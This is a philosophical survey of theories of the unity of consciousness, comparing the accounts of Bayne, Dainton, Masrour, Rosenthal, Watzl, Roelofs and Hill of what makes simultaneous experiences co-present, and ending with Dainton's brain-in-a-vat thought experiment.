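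In a related argument, Tye says that if Ann's sight is co-present with her total experience, then on Bayne's account some experience must include both, and that experience would have to be larger than the total one. Bayne answers that everything is a part of itself in the technical sense of "part", so the total experience already includes both. Similarly, writing a book includes writing its first sentence, and we do not need a larger action to unite the two.

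But Dainton can also answer the regress by saying that co-presence is a way of having experiences, so this reply does not favour Bayne's account over its rivals. Bayne adds that we have experiences in this way when they are parts of one experience, and the question is how much this addition explains.

### Which wholes count

On a liberal view of parts and wholes, any two things make up a third, so my smelling coffee and your hearing a siren are parts of a single object. But they are not co-present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses a smell and a sound in this way to show that being parts of one whole is not enough for co-presence.

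The obvious answer for Bayne is that the whole must itself be an experience. There is nothing it is like for anyone to have my smell together with your sound, so the whole they make up is not an experience. But by this test, Ann's sight and hearing make up an experience only if there is something it is like to have both at once, which was the definition of co-presence. Bayne's method of counting does not help much either. We would need to know whether Ann has one complex phenomenal property that covers the sight and the sound or only two simpler ones, and this again seems to be the question of whether her experiences are co-present.

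Critics of the book have made versions of this point. Shoemaker (2011), in a review of *The Unity of Consciousness*, complains that the account "tells us little" without some explanation of what parthood or subsumption consists in. Masrour (2014), in *Unity, Mereology and Connectivity*, asks why we should not reverse the order of explanation. Bayne thinks that experiences are co-present because they are parts of one experience, but someone else could say that they make up one experience because they are co-present, or only that the two conditions always occur together. Masrour argues that to choose between these views, we would need to know when experiences make up a larger one, and Bayne does not tell us.

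Bayne could support his order of explanation by arguing that a total experience is more fundamental than its parts, which exist only as constituents of it. He defends this view in a later chapter. It is close to the view of the philosopher John Searle, who thinks that sights and sounds are modifications of a single conscious field rather than components from which we assemble it. However, Bayne insists that his account of co-presence is neutral on whether the parts or the whole are more fundamental. This neutrality is hard to maintain, because if the parts were more fundamental, something would have to make them into one experience, and the natural candidate is their co-presence. So Bayne's account seems to need the further claim that the whole is more fundamental, and an argument for that claim which does not already rely on co-presence.

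Bayne and Chalmers have a more modest defence. They argue that their account connects the question of what makes a state conscious with the question of what makes two conscious states co-present, which might have had separate answers. If co-presence is just a matter of a combined state being conscious, then any theory of what makes a state conscious also explains co-presence. For example, on the higher-order thought theory, associated with David Rosenthal, a mental state is conscious if the person has a suitable thought that she is in it. Ann might think that she is seeing and also think that she is hearing, without thinking that she is doing both. On this theory, she would then have two conscious states but no conscious state that combined them. Bayne and Chalmers conclude that the theory conflicts with the unity thesis.

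So the account has some content, since it implies that we should look for an explanation of co-presence in whatever makes a combined state conscious. But then the theory of consciousness provides the explanation, and calling the combined state a whole adds little.

### Looking for the total experience

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hill objects that however hard he tries, he cannot find by introspection a total experience that encompasses all the others he is having. He thinks that several different relations are taken for co-presence, so he does not need a total experience. Bayne, who replied to Hill and other critics in *Replies to commentators* (2014), denies that introspection fails to reveal such an experience.

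This looks like a stalemate, and it matters more to Bayne than to most of his opponents. In *Motivating the Unity Thesis*, a later chapter of his book, he writes that the claim that each subject has a single total experience draws its plausibility largely from introspection. It is also unclear what Hill would have to find. A total experience would include the sight of the room and the ache in his back, so failing to find it as a further item beside them would not show that he lacks one. Hill could answer that he has looked for something that includes them all and has found only smaller groups.

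Tye offers a more general reason to distrust this search. He thinks that when people try to examine their visual experiences, they see through them to the world. If so, they are not aware of their experiences at all, let alone of a relation between them. Bayne replies that, on his way of counting experiences, someone who notices that they are having the experience characteristic of tasting coffee is already aware of an experience. He also argues that if someone experiences an apple, a trumpet and an itch together, the underlying experiences must be unified too. This is a reasonable answer to Tye, but Bayne assumes that people find all the contents together when they introspect, which Hill could deny.

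Introspection may not be able to settle the matter for either side. Masrour suggests that it is limited by working memory, in which case nobody can survey everything they experience at a given moment. Sperling's participants may likewise have experienced more letters than they could report. Someone like Hill could therefore have a total experience without ever being able to survey all of it. But people who feel sure they have one may be generalising from the few experiences they can attend to together.

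Mendelovici adds that introspection would be bad at detecting disunity. She cannot tell by introspection that her experiences are separate from yours, because she cannot introspect yours. Likewise, a person with two separate fields of experience might completely overlook one when making judgements within the other. At best, people can tell by introspection that the experiences they notice are co-present, and Mendelovici thinks this only weakly supports the claim that all their experiences are.

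## The view that one subject holds experiences together

Mendelovici cannot introspect your experiences because they are yours and not hers. This suggests that experiences may be co-present because one subject has them. Ann's sight of the snap and her hearing of it are both hers, while the other hearing is Ben's. Rosenthal, in Interalia Magazine's *Awareness and Identification of Self*, writes that people typically take the self to bind together all of someone's simultaneous mental states. He quotes Kant's remark that representations can be mine only if they "all belong to one self-consciousness". Philosophers who develop this idea disagree about what a subject must be like, or must do, to bring experiences together.

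### A single act of awareness

A subject might bring experiences together by being aware of them, most familiarly through introspection. Dainton considers the claim that experiences are co-present because a single act of introspection takes them in, or could take them in. Against it, he describes someone who stops in a park to examine a strange shrub while a child cries nearby. She still hears the crying, sees the sky and feels herself standing upright. If she introspects her experience of the shrub, it is still co-present with these other experiences, which she is not introspecting. But she cannot introspect the togetherness of an introspected experience and an unintrospected one, since she would have to introspect both. Introspection can also change an experience. A slight headache may get worse when someone concentrates on it, so the headache they could have introspected is not quite the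 one they had.

The view that Dainton calls the A-thesis relies on a more constant kind of awareness. On this view, every experience consists of a content, such as a colour or a sound, and an awareness of that content. Contents are co-present if and only if they fall under a single awareness, and this is what makes them co-present. This awareness does not depend on attention, and defenders of the thesis usually think that it has no parts and no colour, shape or feeling of its own. The thesis does not require a subject, and Dainton distinguishes it from the claim that every experience has an owner. But he thinks that the two fit together naturally, because a philosopher could say that a subject is whatever can be aware of contents in this way.

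Dainton asks how anyone could detect such an awareness. G. E. Moore thought he had. When he tried to introspect a sensation of blue, he could see only the blue, and his awareness of it seemed transparent, or "diaphanous". Yet he claimed that people can make out the awareness if they look carefully and know that there is something to find. Dainton replies that if the awareness has no character at all, there is nothing to find. Moore could tell that he was conscious of blue, but this does not show that his consciousness had a second component besides the blue. A defender of the A-thesis could concede this and argue that we should infer the awareness because it explains why a sight and a sound are experienced together.

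Another of Dainton's objections applies even to an inferred awareness. As Meehan reports it, an awareness that only reveals experiences, without adding anything to them, cannot make them co-present. Ann's sight and hearing would already have their phenomenal character, and so be experiences, whether or not the awareness revealed them. This better supports the claim that the awareness is not needed to make them conscious than the claim that it could not join them. Still, it is hard to see how an awareness that adds nothing to them could join them.

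Counting acts of awareness raises another problem. The A-thesis implies that the movement and the sound would not be co-present if Ann were aware of them through separate acts. So she must perform a single act. But acts with no character of their own do not differ in ways that would help us count them. It would be circular to say that she performs one act because the contents are co-present. If we instead say that she performs one act because one subject is aware of both contents, then the subject explains their co-presence.

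### One owner

A philosopher could therefore leave out the act of awareness and appeal directly to the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peacocke argued in 2014 that experiences are co-present because they belong to the same subject.

This account is a truism unless Ann's being one subject is a fact that does not depend on how her experiences are related to each other. It also implies the unity thesis, because if belonging to one subject makes simultaneous experiences co-present, no subject can have two that are not. But it readily explains why Ann's sight is not co-present with Ben's hearing. It also doesn't require Ann to think about herself, so it could apply to infants and animals.

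However, having the same owner does not usually bring things together. Ann might own two umbrellas and keep them in different cities. Even beliefs can remain apart, as with the man who never connects the time of his train with the time of his meeting. A defender of the account could reply that an experience, unlike an umbrella, is a way that things are *for* its subject. If there is a movement and a sound for the same subject, it may seem obvious that she has the two together. But this reply assumes that if Ann has both experiences, there is something it is like for her to have them together. That follows from the unity thesis, which an account like Peacocke's must derive from what a subject is rather than assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a similar concern about oneness-first accounts in general, that the "oneness" they appeal to may be too close to co-presence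 to help us understand it.

### Thoughts about a single thinker

Rosenthal and Meehan think we can explain unity without a subject that unifies anything. They start from the higher-order thought theory, on which Ann's sight is conscious because she has a thought that she is seeing. She does not notice this thought because it is not usually conscious itself.

Defenders of the theory can answer Dainton's complaint about an awareness that only reveals experiences. Dainton assumes that sensations are already experiences before anyone is aware of them. Meehan denies this, citing evidence that people can perceive things unconsciously. If Meehan is right, the higher-order thought makes an unconscious state conscious without changing its colour or sound.

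Meehan first considers the idea that two states are co-present if the same higher-order thought is about both. He might think, for instance, that he is both having a sensation of blue and thinking that Sundays are melancholy. This idea has an advantage over spatial accounts because a single thought can be about both states even if one of them has no location. But people can have several thoughts at once, so a single higher-order thought may not be about all of someone's conscious states. Meehan therefore adopts a proposal of Rosenthal's, which applies to Ann roughly as follows.

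1. Ann thinks "I am seeing a movement", which makes her sight conscious.
2. She separately thinks "I am hearing a snap", which makes her hearing conscious.
3. In each thought, "I" automatically refers to whoever is thinking that thought.
4. This does not guarantee that "I" refers to the same thinker in both.
5. Ann tacitly assumes that it does.
6. So it seems to her that her sight and her hearing belong to one subject, and that they are unified.

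Meehan compares this to losing one's keys. Someone thinks "my keys were here a minute ago" and assumes that "here" is where she put them down. Often it is not, so she cannot find them. The two places seem the same only because she assumes they are. Similarly, Ann's states can seem to belong to one thinker even if no single self is conscious of them all. In *Unity of Consciousness and the Self* (2003), Rosenthal says that the "so-called unity of consciousness" consists in our compelling sense that all our conscious states belong to a single subject.

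### Is apparent togetherness enough?

This account explains why people would believe that their experiences are unified. To explain co-presence, it also has to show that being unified is nothing more than seeming unified. That claim is not absurd, because if it seems to someone that she is in agony, it would be odd to reply that she only seems to be, and perhaps togetherness is similar. Mendelovici's doubts about introspection also help Meehan, because they weaken the evidence for any deeper unity that his account leaves out.

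But the tacit assumption is about who has the experiences, not whether she has them together. Ann also assumes that the person who had yesterday's headache is the person now hearing a snap, and she does not experience the headache and the snap together. Meehan uses the same assumption to explain unity over time, so it cannot by itself distinguish experiences had together from experiences had a day apart. Adding that the experiences must be simultaneous would not be enough, because Ann might have two simultaneous experiences and correctly assume that both are hers without there being anything it is like to have both.

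Suppose instead that the movement and the sound really do seem to Ann to be together. It is hard to see how they could unless a single state of hers concerned both. On the higher-order thought theory, the obvious candidate is a single thought that she is seeing the movement and hearing the sound. But Meehan gave up that proposal because he could not guarantee that such thoughts always occur. If the assumption about a common thinker brings Ann's sight and hearing into one thought, that thought unifies them and the assumption seems unnecessary. If it does not, Ann is disposed to say that both are hers, but we seem to have no explanation of what it is like for her to have them together.

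Another difficulty is which thoughts the assumption covers. Ann assumes that all of *her* first-person thoughts refer to one thinker, and makes no such assumption about Ben's. Meehan can explain this without a self by saying that processes in Ann's brain, presumably ones that influence one another in the right way, treat certain thoughts as having a common thinker. But then the account relies on how Ann's brain integrates her thoughts, not only on what she assumes.

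Friesen (2014) also argues that Rosenthal's theory fails as a general account of conscious unity, although he notes that parts of it can appeal to people who don't accept higher-order theories. One part worth keeping is its explanation of why people think of themselves as single subjects. They may be right, but they would probably think this even if they were wrong.

### Bayne's virtual self

Bayne agrees that the self does not have to be a real thing that unifies experiences, but he does not treat their unity as merely apparent. He thinks the self is a virtual object, which exists only insofar as a stream of consciousness represents it, much as a character exists only insofar as a novel represents them. The experiences in a stream present themselves as belonging to one self, and on this view there is no further fact about what that self is. A self's experiences are bound to be co-present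 because Bayne counts one self for each unified stream, not because the self does anything to the experiences.

Much of this self-representation is bodily. In *The Body*, another chapter of his book, Bayne describes the body as the object in which people feel their sensations and around which they perceive everything else. Someone who touches a table feels both the table and the hand that touches it. Vision, by contrast, locates her at the origin of the visual field, but as far as vision goes, she could be a mere point. Yet if her foot aches, she does not have to work out that the thing with the aching foot is also the thing at the origin of the visual field. Bayne thinks both experiences present that thing as *her*.

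The philosopher José Bermúdez has argued that bodily sensations and sight locate things in different ways, which might seem to threaten this link. We can ask which of two trees is further from us, but it makes no sense to ask whether an itch is further away than a pain, because no point in the body counts as "me". Bermúdez thinks we locate a sensation first within a body part, such as the foot, and then by the angles of the joints between that part and the torso.

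Bayne accepts much of this but thinks that the two kinds of location still connect. If your right hand hurts and you pick up a glass with it, the pain will seem closer to the glass than to a book on the table. If you then swap the glass for the book, the pain will seem closer to the book. He also cites experiments in which people held a sponge cube in each hand and reported whether they felt a vibration at the thumb or the index finger. They were slower and less accurate when a light flashed at a different height from the vibration. For vibrations to the right hand, lights on the cube in that hand produced a delay of more than 60 milliseconds, while lights on the other cube produced a delay of 20 milliseconds or less. When people crossed their arms, lights on the cube in the right hand still had the larger effect. This is good evidence that the brain relates touch and sight to a common layout,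 though the experiments directly measured people's judgements, not their experience of a single body.

William James suggested that the "warm animal feeling" of one's own body might ground the unity of consciousness. Bayne doubts that this feeling can explain all unity, since trying to remember a telephone number, for example, does not seem to involve any sense of having a body. People with depersonalisation feel detached from their bodies or minds and may describe themselves as a "mere bundle of thoughts". People with Cotard's delusion, a related condition, may insist that their body is a corpse. Bayne thinks that these patients still feel their sensations in one body and see the world from it, but no longer identify with it emotionally. He finds no sign that their experiences are no longer unified.

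These cases are awkward for Rosenthal if the "compelling sense" of a single subject has to be a feeling. One man with depersonalisation, a friend of the philosopher Galen Strawson, kept having the thought "I don't exist". But he still used the word "I", and he knew the thought had to occur in a centre of consciousness. Rosenthal could say that the man had lost a feeling of selfhood but still tacitly assumed that his first-person thoughts had one thinker. Bayne can say something similar about the virtual self, since he does not require people to feel at home in the body around which their experience is organised.

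One could object to Bayne's proposal that a virtual self cannot have experiences, any more than a fictional detective can solve a real crime. Bayne could reply that the organism has the experiences, in the sense that they occur in it, while the self is whoever the experiences present as having them. This division seems reasonable, but it leaves two things that we might call the subject, the organism and the self.

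### How many subjects?

The choice between them matters because anyone who explains co-presence by appeal to a single subject needs to say what makes it one subject and not two. How we count subjects makes no difference in the case of Ann and Ben, but it does for Crutchfield's creature, which has one body and two unconnected brains.

If subjects are organisms, the creature is one subject. This way of counting subjects is not circular, because we can identify an animal without knowing which of its experiences are co-present. But the creature's two experiences of a cup do not seem to be co-present, so belonging to one subject is not enough to make experiences co-present. Some philosophers think actual people also have experiences that are not co-present after surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Others, including Elizabeth Schechter, think such a patient is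 one person but contains two subjects. If they are right, belonging to one subject and belonging to one person are different explanations of co-presence.

Bayne, who uses a biological notion of a subject when he states the unity thesis, has a good reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he claims only that the thesis holds as a matter of biological necessity. Human beings are designed to have simultaneous experiences that are co-present, much as their hearts are designed to pump blood. An imaginary creature with two brains does not refute this claim, just as a damaged heart does not refute the claim about hearts. (Bayne also denies that the surgery produces two streams.) The appeal to biological necessity protects the unity thesis for human beings, but it suggests that co-presence is explained by how human brains work, not by the fact that one animal has both experiences.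 Crutchfield's creature could presumably have a sight and a sound that were co-present within one of its brains, as well as a pair in separate brains that were not co-present, and both pairs would belong to the same animal.

We could instead count subjects by how their minds work. Bayne calls Borgy, his imaginary being with three bodies, a single subject partly because Borgy's perceptions all feed into one system for thought and action. By this standard, which is defined without reference to co-presence, Crutchfield's creature is two subjects. But the standard is close to access unity, and Sperling's experiment suggests that people can experience things together without having them all available together. A defender could require only that the contents influence one another closely enough, even if a bottleneck keeps the person from using them all at once. That might well be the right account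 of what produces co-presence, but it would explain co-presence by integration, whereas Peacocke explains it by the subject.

The remaining option is to count one subject for each set of co-present experiences, so that the creature is two subjects because it has two separate sets. Bayne can do this for virtual selves, because he does not use them to explain why experiences are co-present. Anyone who does want to explain this would be arguing in a circle. Ann's sight and hearing would be co-present because they belong to one subject, and they would belong to one subject because they are co-present. Subjects also seem to survive dreamless sleep, when they have no experiences to count. Dainton became interested in co-presence after coming to think that a subject's identity might depend on how its *capacities* for experience are related. That would allow for dreamless sleep, but if capacities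 belong to one subject when they can produce co-present experiences, subjects are still explained by co-presence.

The best reply for an account like Peacocke's is to distinguish how we count subjects from what makes them distinct. We might count the people in a dark room by listening for different voices, but they would still be different people if they were all silent. Likewise, co-presence might be our evidence that there is one subject without being what makes it one. This removes the circle, but we then need to know what a subject is, apart from its body, its cognitive organisation and the unity of its experiences. If being one subject is basic, the account explains co-presence by something at least as obscure. People can recognise what it is like to hear a snap while seeing a hand move, but Dainton's question to Moore applies equally to a subject with no character of its own.

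## The view that the relation comes before the perspective

If we cannot say what a subject is without mentioning co-presence, we might start from co-presence instead, as Dainton does. He thinks that Ann's sight of the snap and her hearing of it are co-present, and that no other fact about her experience makes them so. On this view, a perspective at a given moment is a collection of experiences that are co-present with one another and with nothing outside the collection. Ann and Ben have different perspectives because her experiences are not co-present with his.

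### What "basic" means

Calling co-presence basic means that we cannot analyse it in terms of any other feature of what experience is like. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the relation could still be identical with something in the brain, or depend on it. Similarly, someone could believe that pain is a brain process but cannot be defined in terms of other feelings. A basic relation can also have a definite structure. For example, Dainton argues that co-presence is transitive, which would prevent two perspectives from overlapping.

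Dainton describes experience as "self-unifying". In a passage that Revonsuo quotes, he says that we can understand the unity within experience without looking to anything "above, beyond or external to experience itself". He mostly means that no act of awareness, container or owner has to join experiences together, not that experiences do something to join themselves. This fits with what he calls the Simple Conception of experience, on which a sound or a colour is conscious in itself and does not need a separate awareness directed at it. If there is no such awareness to unify sounds and colours, the natural place to look for their unity is in the relations among them.

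Revonsuo complains that Dainton's explanation stops too early. It is roughly as if someone said that a dry-stone wall, which has no mortar, stands because of how its stones rest on one another, but didn't explain how weight and friction keep them up.

### Does naming the relation explain anything?

Revonsuo agrees with Dainton that scientists need a careful description of consciousness before they can explain it, but he thinks the word "co-consciousness" only labels the unity we wanted to understand. Biologists explain a complex feature of an organism by finding simpler parts and processes that make it intelligible, as when they explain muscle contraction by the sliding of protein filaments. Revonsuo wants this kind of explanation for consciousness, which he regards as one level of organisation in the brain. A correlation would not satisfy him, because even if a certain pattern of brain activity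 occurred whenever two experiences were co-present, we would still need to know why it produced unity.

Revonsuo also criticises Dainton for concentrating on typical streams of consciousness. Psychologists have learned how the normal mind is organised partly by studying which abilities people lose and keep after brain injuries. Revonsuo expects that cases in which some aspect of unity breaks down will likewise reveal the mechanisms behind unity.

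Dainton, who answered Revonsuo in *Unity in the Void* (2004), can accept much of this and still claim that co-presence is basic, because the two philosophers are largely asking different questions. Masrour makes the difference explicit in *Unity of Consciousness* by asking which "personal-level" facts, meaning facts that are present to consciousness, account for unity. The fact that certain brain processes belong to one loop between the cortex and the thalamus would not count. Such a loop might explain why Ann has two experiences together, but Dainton's objection to causal accounts would still apply, since we would not know what it is for her to have them together.

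Revonsuo is right, however, that if understanding unity includes knowing why it occurs, we need to look outside experience. In that case, Dainton's statement that experience is self-unifying is too strong, though it is more defensible as a claim about what unity is. But Revonsuo's own standard is hard to meet, because even if the brain contained the spatially organised field he proposes, we could still ask why that field should make a person feel an itch and hear a clock together.

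### The objection from parsimony

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hill objected in 2018 that Dainton's account violates Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more than we need. On this view, we should accept a basic relation only if it provides better explanations than the alternatives, and it is not clear that Dainton's does.

Dainton argues for the relation largely by eliminating competing accounts. Such an argument is weaker if it leaves out a competitor, and philosophers have proposed new ones since his book appeared. But most of the competing accounts also rely on something basic. Masrour points out that accounts that start from one experience, one content or one subject treat its oneness as basic. So Dainton does not obviously assume more than his rivals do. A critic who appeals to parsimony must explain co-presence in terms of something we already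 had to accept.

### Masrour's chains of experiences

Masrour thinks he has such an account. People often experience things as related. He sees his hand as resting on the keyboard, for instance, and he experiences the singing of birds outside as the cause of his elation. He thinks that people also experience events as following one another, emotions as directed at particular objects, and beliefs as justified by what they perceive. His "connectivity view" uses these experiences of relations to build up a unified consciousness:

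1. An experience of a relation can be attached to experiences of the things it relates. Attachment is basic, in that no other personal-level fact explains it.
2. Two experiences are directly linked if an experience of a relation connects them by being attached to both. (Masrour calls this "binding", but it covers far more than the joining of features into one object.)
3. There is a path between two experiences if they are directly linked, or if a chain of direct links leads from one to the other.
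4. A set of experiences is unified because a single path includes all of them.

Experiences can therefore be unified without being directly linked. Masrour may experience no particular relation between the keyboard and his elation, but the singing connects them. He hears it as coming from a different part of the same space as the keyboard, and he experiences it as the cause of his elation.

This account is more informative than its rivals. When someone sees a book and feels a pain together, Bayne and Chalmers have nothing to add about *how* the two are together. Masrour can always add something, such as that the person experiences the pain as being in the hand that holds the book. He also expects the account to appeal to sceptics like Hill, who can at least find spatial unity when he introspects. The account also does not require consciousness to have a centre. Several groups of closely linked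 experiences could make up one consciousness even if only a few links ran between the groups. Masrour calls this arrangement "feudal", a term he borrows from Bayne.

Masrour counts it as a further advantage that the account works the same way for experiences at different times. This may be a reason to doubt that it explains co-presence. A chain of felt successions could lead from the taste of someone's breakfast to her headache that evening, but there is nothing it is like for her to have those two experiences at once. The chain seems to explain why they belong to one stream of consciousness, which is a weaker relation than co-presence. Masrour could avoid this problem by allowing only chains of simultaneous experiences, but the account would then be less uniform.

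### The bang and the flash

Suppose Ann hears a bang from a fuse box, sees a flash, and experiences the bang as causing the flash. Dainton and Masrour agree that her experiences of the bang and the flash are co-present, but they disagree about why.

On Dainton's account, Ann's hearing of the bang, her sight of the flash and her impression of a causal link are each co-present with the other two. The impression adds to what her experience is like, but it does not make the hearing and the sight co-present. If it faded because she noticed someone with a camera, they would be just as co-present. On Masrour's account, the hearing and the sight are co-present because the impression is attached to both. If it faded, they would stay co-present only if another path connected them. There usually would be one. For example, Ann might see the flash just above the place the bang came from. So it is hard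 to find an everyday case that decides between the two accounts.

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that adding content to experiences that are not unified will unify them only if the new content is already unified with them. Masrour discusses a version of this objection involving one subject with two streams of consciousness, but it can also be made with Ann and Ben. Suppose Ben sees the flash exactly as Ann does. Ann's impression that a bang caused a flash like this fits his visual experience as well as it fits hers. But this impression does not make her hearing of the bang co-present with his sight of the flash.

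Masrour replies that he never claimed an experience with the right content is enough. It must also be attached to the experiences it links, and Ann's impression is attached to her own sight and not to Ben's. An opponent might say the impression is attached to her sight because the two are already co-present. Masrour thinks this begs the question, since he takes attachment to be basic.

Masrour is entitled to leave something unexplained, just as Dainton is. But attachment now looks very similar to co-presence, the relation it was supposed to explain. It connects Ann's experiences with one another and not with Ben's, and matching content is not enough to produce it. Dainton could even define attachment by saying that an experience of a relation is attached to two other experiences when it is co-present with both and concerns the things they present. This definition gives the right result for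 Ann and Ben, and it treats attachment as one case of co-presence, which also holds between a twinge and a melody. Masrour instead has to derive co-presence in general from attachment.

The content of Ann's impression also favours Dainton's order. An experience of causing is hard to imagine without a cause and an effect. If her impression includes the bang and the flash, it is already an experience of the two together, so it involves co-presence before it links anything. If it does not include them, it is only an impression of something making something else happen, and attachment has to supply the bang and the flash. This second description seems a less natural account of what it is like to hear a bang set off a flash.

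The felt causal link, like felt contrast, therefore guarantees that the hearing and the sight are co-present, but probably does not create their co-presence. Similarly, two people can waltz together only if they are already in the same room.

Masrour's order would be more attractive if every co-present pair of experiences had a path between them. Emotions are a difficult case, and he suggests several ways to link them to perceptions. Joy may consist partly in feeling disposed to jump, dance or sing, which would connect it with experiences of the body. People also feel fear as caused by the sight of a snake, or love as directed at a person. Failing that, someone might experience an emotion as simultaneous with what she perceives. But Masrour himself distinguishes experiencing two things simultaneously from experiencing them *as* simultaneous. If a woman reads a novel with a vague unease that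 she has not connected with anything, it is not obvious that she also experiences the unease and the printed words as simultaneous.

When Masrour tries to imagine an emotion with no links to the person's other experiences, he becomes less confident that it would belong to the same point of view. This is some evidence for his account, but a person with such an emotion would be so unlike us that we might lose confidence in almost any judgement about her.

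### Foreground, background and distance

Other relation-first accounts appeal to attention. In *Attentional Organization and the Unity of Consciousness*, Watzl (2014) argues that attention arranges experiences, such as hearing jazz, seeing letters on a screen, feeling an itch and thinking about philosophy, into a foreground and a background, and that this arrangement gives a person a perspective. The foreground need not be what is closest in space, since someone looking at a page may be attending to a distant siren. Watzl compares attention to a chemical bond. Without a bond, a hydrogen ion and a chlorine ion at opposite ends of the universe do not make up a molecule. Similarly, in his view, experiences that attention does not connect would not make up a conscious perspective.

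The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as an analysis of unity in terms of relations, but Watzl assumes, like Bayne, that co-present experiences are parts of one experience, and he remains neutral about what explains this. His claim concerns what it is for something to be a conscious experience. He also considers an argument that the attentional arrangement makes the whole experience more fundamental than its parts. Bayne's account needed an argument of this kind, but Watzl finds this one inconclusive because it succeeds on one way of counting experiences and fails on another.

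If we use attention to explain co-presence, the question of which comes first returns. Ann's itch can be in the background of the jazz she hears, but not of the jazz Ben hears, however little attention she pays to the itch. It seems that an experience can be in the background only if it is had together with something more prominent, in which case being in the background already requires co-presence. Roelofs (2014), in *What are the Dimensions of the Conscious Field?*, reports that Watzl's earlier work treated the relation of being more peripheral as basic. That would avoid the circle, but it would replace Dainton's basic relation with another one. The new relation gives more detail about how a perspective is organised, but it also has the strong consequence that a creature whose experiences were all equally prominent would presumably have no perspective at all.

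Roelofs thinks that even this organisation is too simple to justify talk of a conscious "field". As he uses the word, a field has at least two dimensions along which things can be nearer or further apart. Co-presence alone provides none, since two experiences can be had together without being near each other or far apart. Watzl's relation provides one, distance from the focus of attention. But experiences equally far from the focus can still differ in how close they are to each other. Someone writing a paper may be dimly aware of her legs, her feet, her plans for the next section and her memory of the last page. The legs and feet seem to go together, and so do the plans and the memory.

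Roelofs proposes that two experiences are close when attending to one makes the other more likely to enter attention. For example, a person who has been ignoring a mild pain in her foot is more likely to notice it if something draws her attention to her leg. These distances determine how many dimensions the field has. If experience A is 2 units from B, and B is 3 units from C, all three fit on a line when A and C are 1 or 5 units apart. If A and C are 4 units apart, the three form a triangle, and the field needs a second dimension. Four experiences at equal distances from one another would need three dimensions, like the corners of a tetrahedron, and five would need more than three.

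He also suggests a broader measure, causal proximity, which includes other ways experiences directly affect each other because of what they are like. For example, seeing red and seeing blue may produce an experience of contrast, and two contradictory beliefs may produce a sense of tension. An experience is then at the centre of the field when it is, on average, closest to everything else in the field. As attention moves, the distances change, so the field stretches and contracts around its new centre.

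This is a promising description of how experiences are arranged within a perspective, but it is less promising as an analysis of co-presence, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as one. Proximity is a matter of degree, whereas two experiences seem either to be had together or not. Proximity is also a tendency that concerns what would happen if the person's attention shifted, but a faint ache and a hum can be co-present now whatever would happen next. And causal proximity may extend to unconscious states. Roelofs notes that a standing belief that tigers are dangerous can interact directly with the sight of a tiger and produce fear. If the belief is not conscious, it is not co-present with the sight. Roelofs leaves open whether such beliefs belong in the field, but mentions that we could exclude them by requiring conscious unity. The field would then depend on co-presence.

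### Several relations under one name

Hill instead responds to the variety of these proposals with a "multiple relations theory", on which any two unified experiences stand in at least one of several relations that merely resemble one another. Besides joint access, binding and attention, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists availability to a single act of introspection and the integration of the experiences' contents.

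Ann's experiences of the bang and the flash would be unified in several ways, since she can report both, attend to both and represent one as the cause of the other. An itch and a melody might be unified only because she can introspect or report them together. Hill thinks there is no further question about what these two cases have in common. His theory therefore assumes little that is new, since philosophers and psychologists already accept most of the relations on his list for other reasons.

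The theory has trouble with experiences that a person cannot use or examine together. Suppose a twinge and a melody are both at the edge of Ann's awareness, and one stops before she can focus on both. If there is something it is like for her to have both, they may be co-present without standing in any of Hill's relations. He could deny that they are unified, but he would need a reason beyond his list of relations.

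The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also objects that Hill argues only against particular analyses, such as Bayne's and Tye's. Even if those fail, another might succeed, or co-presence might be a general relation that has no analysis, as Dainton thinks. The connectivity view shows that variety alone does not support Hill's conclusion. Masrour recognises as many ways for experiences to be linked as Hill's argument requires, but still explains their unity in one way, by a path that connects them. That account may be wrong, but to rule out every general relation, Hill would need an argument that does not depend on the faults of any one proposal.

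## Could someone's experiences be in two places at once?

Dainton thinks co-presence is a basic relation. If it is, nothing obvious prevents someone from having two experiences together that don't appear in one space. His main argument against the S-thesis is an imaginary case in which, he claims, this happens.

### A body in the sea and eyes on a mountain

Dainton's case is a variation on Daniel Dennett's story "Where Am I?". Scientists remove your brain and keep it alive in a vat. Radio transmitters connect it to your body and to an artificial head with eyes and ears, and the scientists can switch either connection on or off. As Crutchfield retells it, the case has three stages:

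1. The scientists put the artificial head in the audience at a loud concert and switch it on. Your body stays in the laboratory without any sensation.
2. They switch the head off, put your body underwater and switch it on. You feel the water but see and hear nothing.
3. They leave your body on and underwater, take the head to the top of a snowy mountain and switch it on too.

In Meehan's version, you now see a bird on the mountain and hear its call while you still feel the water on your limbs. Dainton thinks you would experience a single space at the concert, and again when only your body was switched on, but in the last stage you would experience two, one containing the bird and the other containing your limbs and the water. You might attend more to one space than the other, but there would still be something it was like to see the bird while feeling the water.

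The physical distance between the mountain and the sea does not matter in itself. Someone who leans on a wall and looks at a star perceives two things that are very far apart, but they seem to be in one space, with the star above the wall. To refute the claim that one space is necessary, Dainton needs your sight of the bird and your feeling of the water to be co-present while the bird and the water do not appear to be in one space. A defender of the S-thesis can deny either condition.

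It is also unclear how much we can learn from imagining such a case. Meehan argues that it would show only that our concept of co-presence differs from the S-thesis, because imagination is not a reliable guide to reality. Crutchfield thinks a difference between the concepts is enough to count against the S-thesis, since the thesis tries to say what co-presence is. That doesn't seem to be enough, because people could once imagine lightning without electrical discharge, although lightning is an electrical discharge. But Crutchfield is right that the case does not have to be possible for human beings, or even under our laws of nature, because if it is possible at all, sharing a space is not part of what co-presence is.

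### Would the two scenes alternate or merge?

Revonsuo doubts that you would experience what Dainton describes. He expects the views of the mountain and the sea to alternate or merge, as conflicting images do when each is shown to a different eye.

You might experience only the mountain or only the sea at any one time, so your sight of the bird and your feeling of the water would not be co-present. Or the two might merge into one odd world. You would seem to have an invisible body on the mountain top, surrounded by a cold, invisible liquid with invisible objects in it. When you swam, you would feel yourself move through the liquid but stay still in relation to the mountain, as if the liquid and everything in it were sliding past the mountain. In this merged world, your experiences would be co-present, but they would also share a space.

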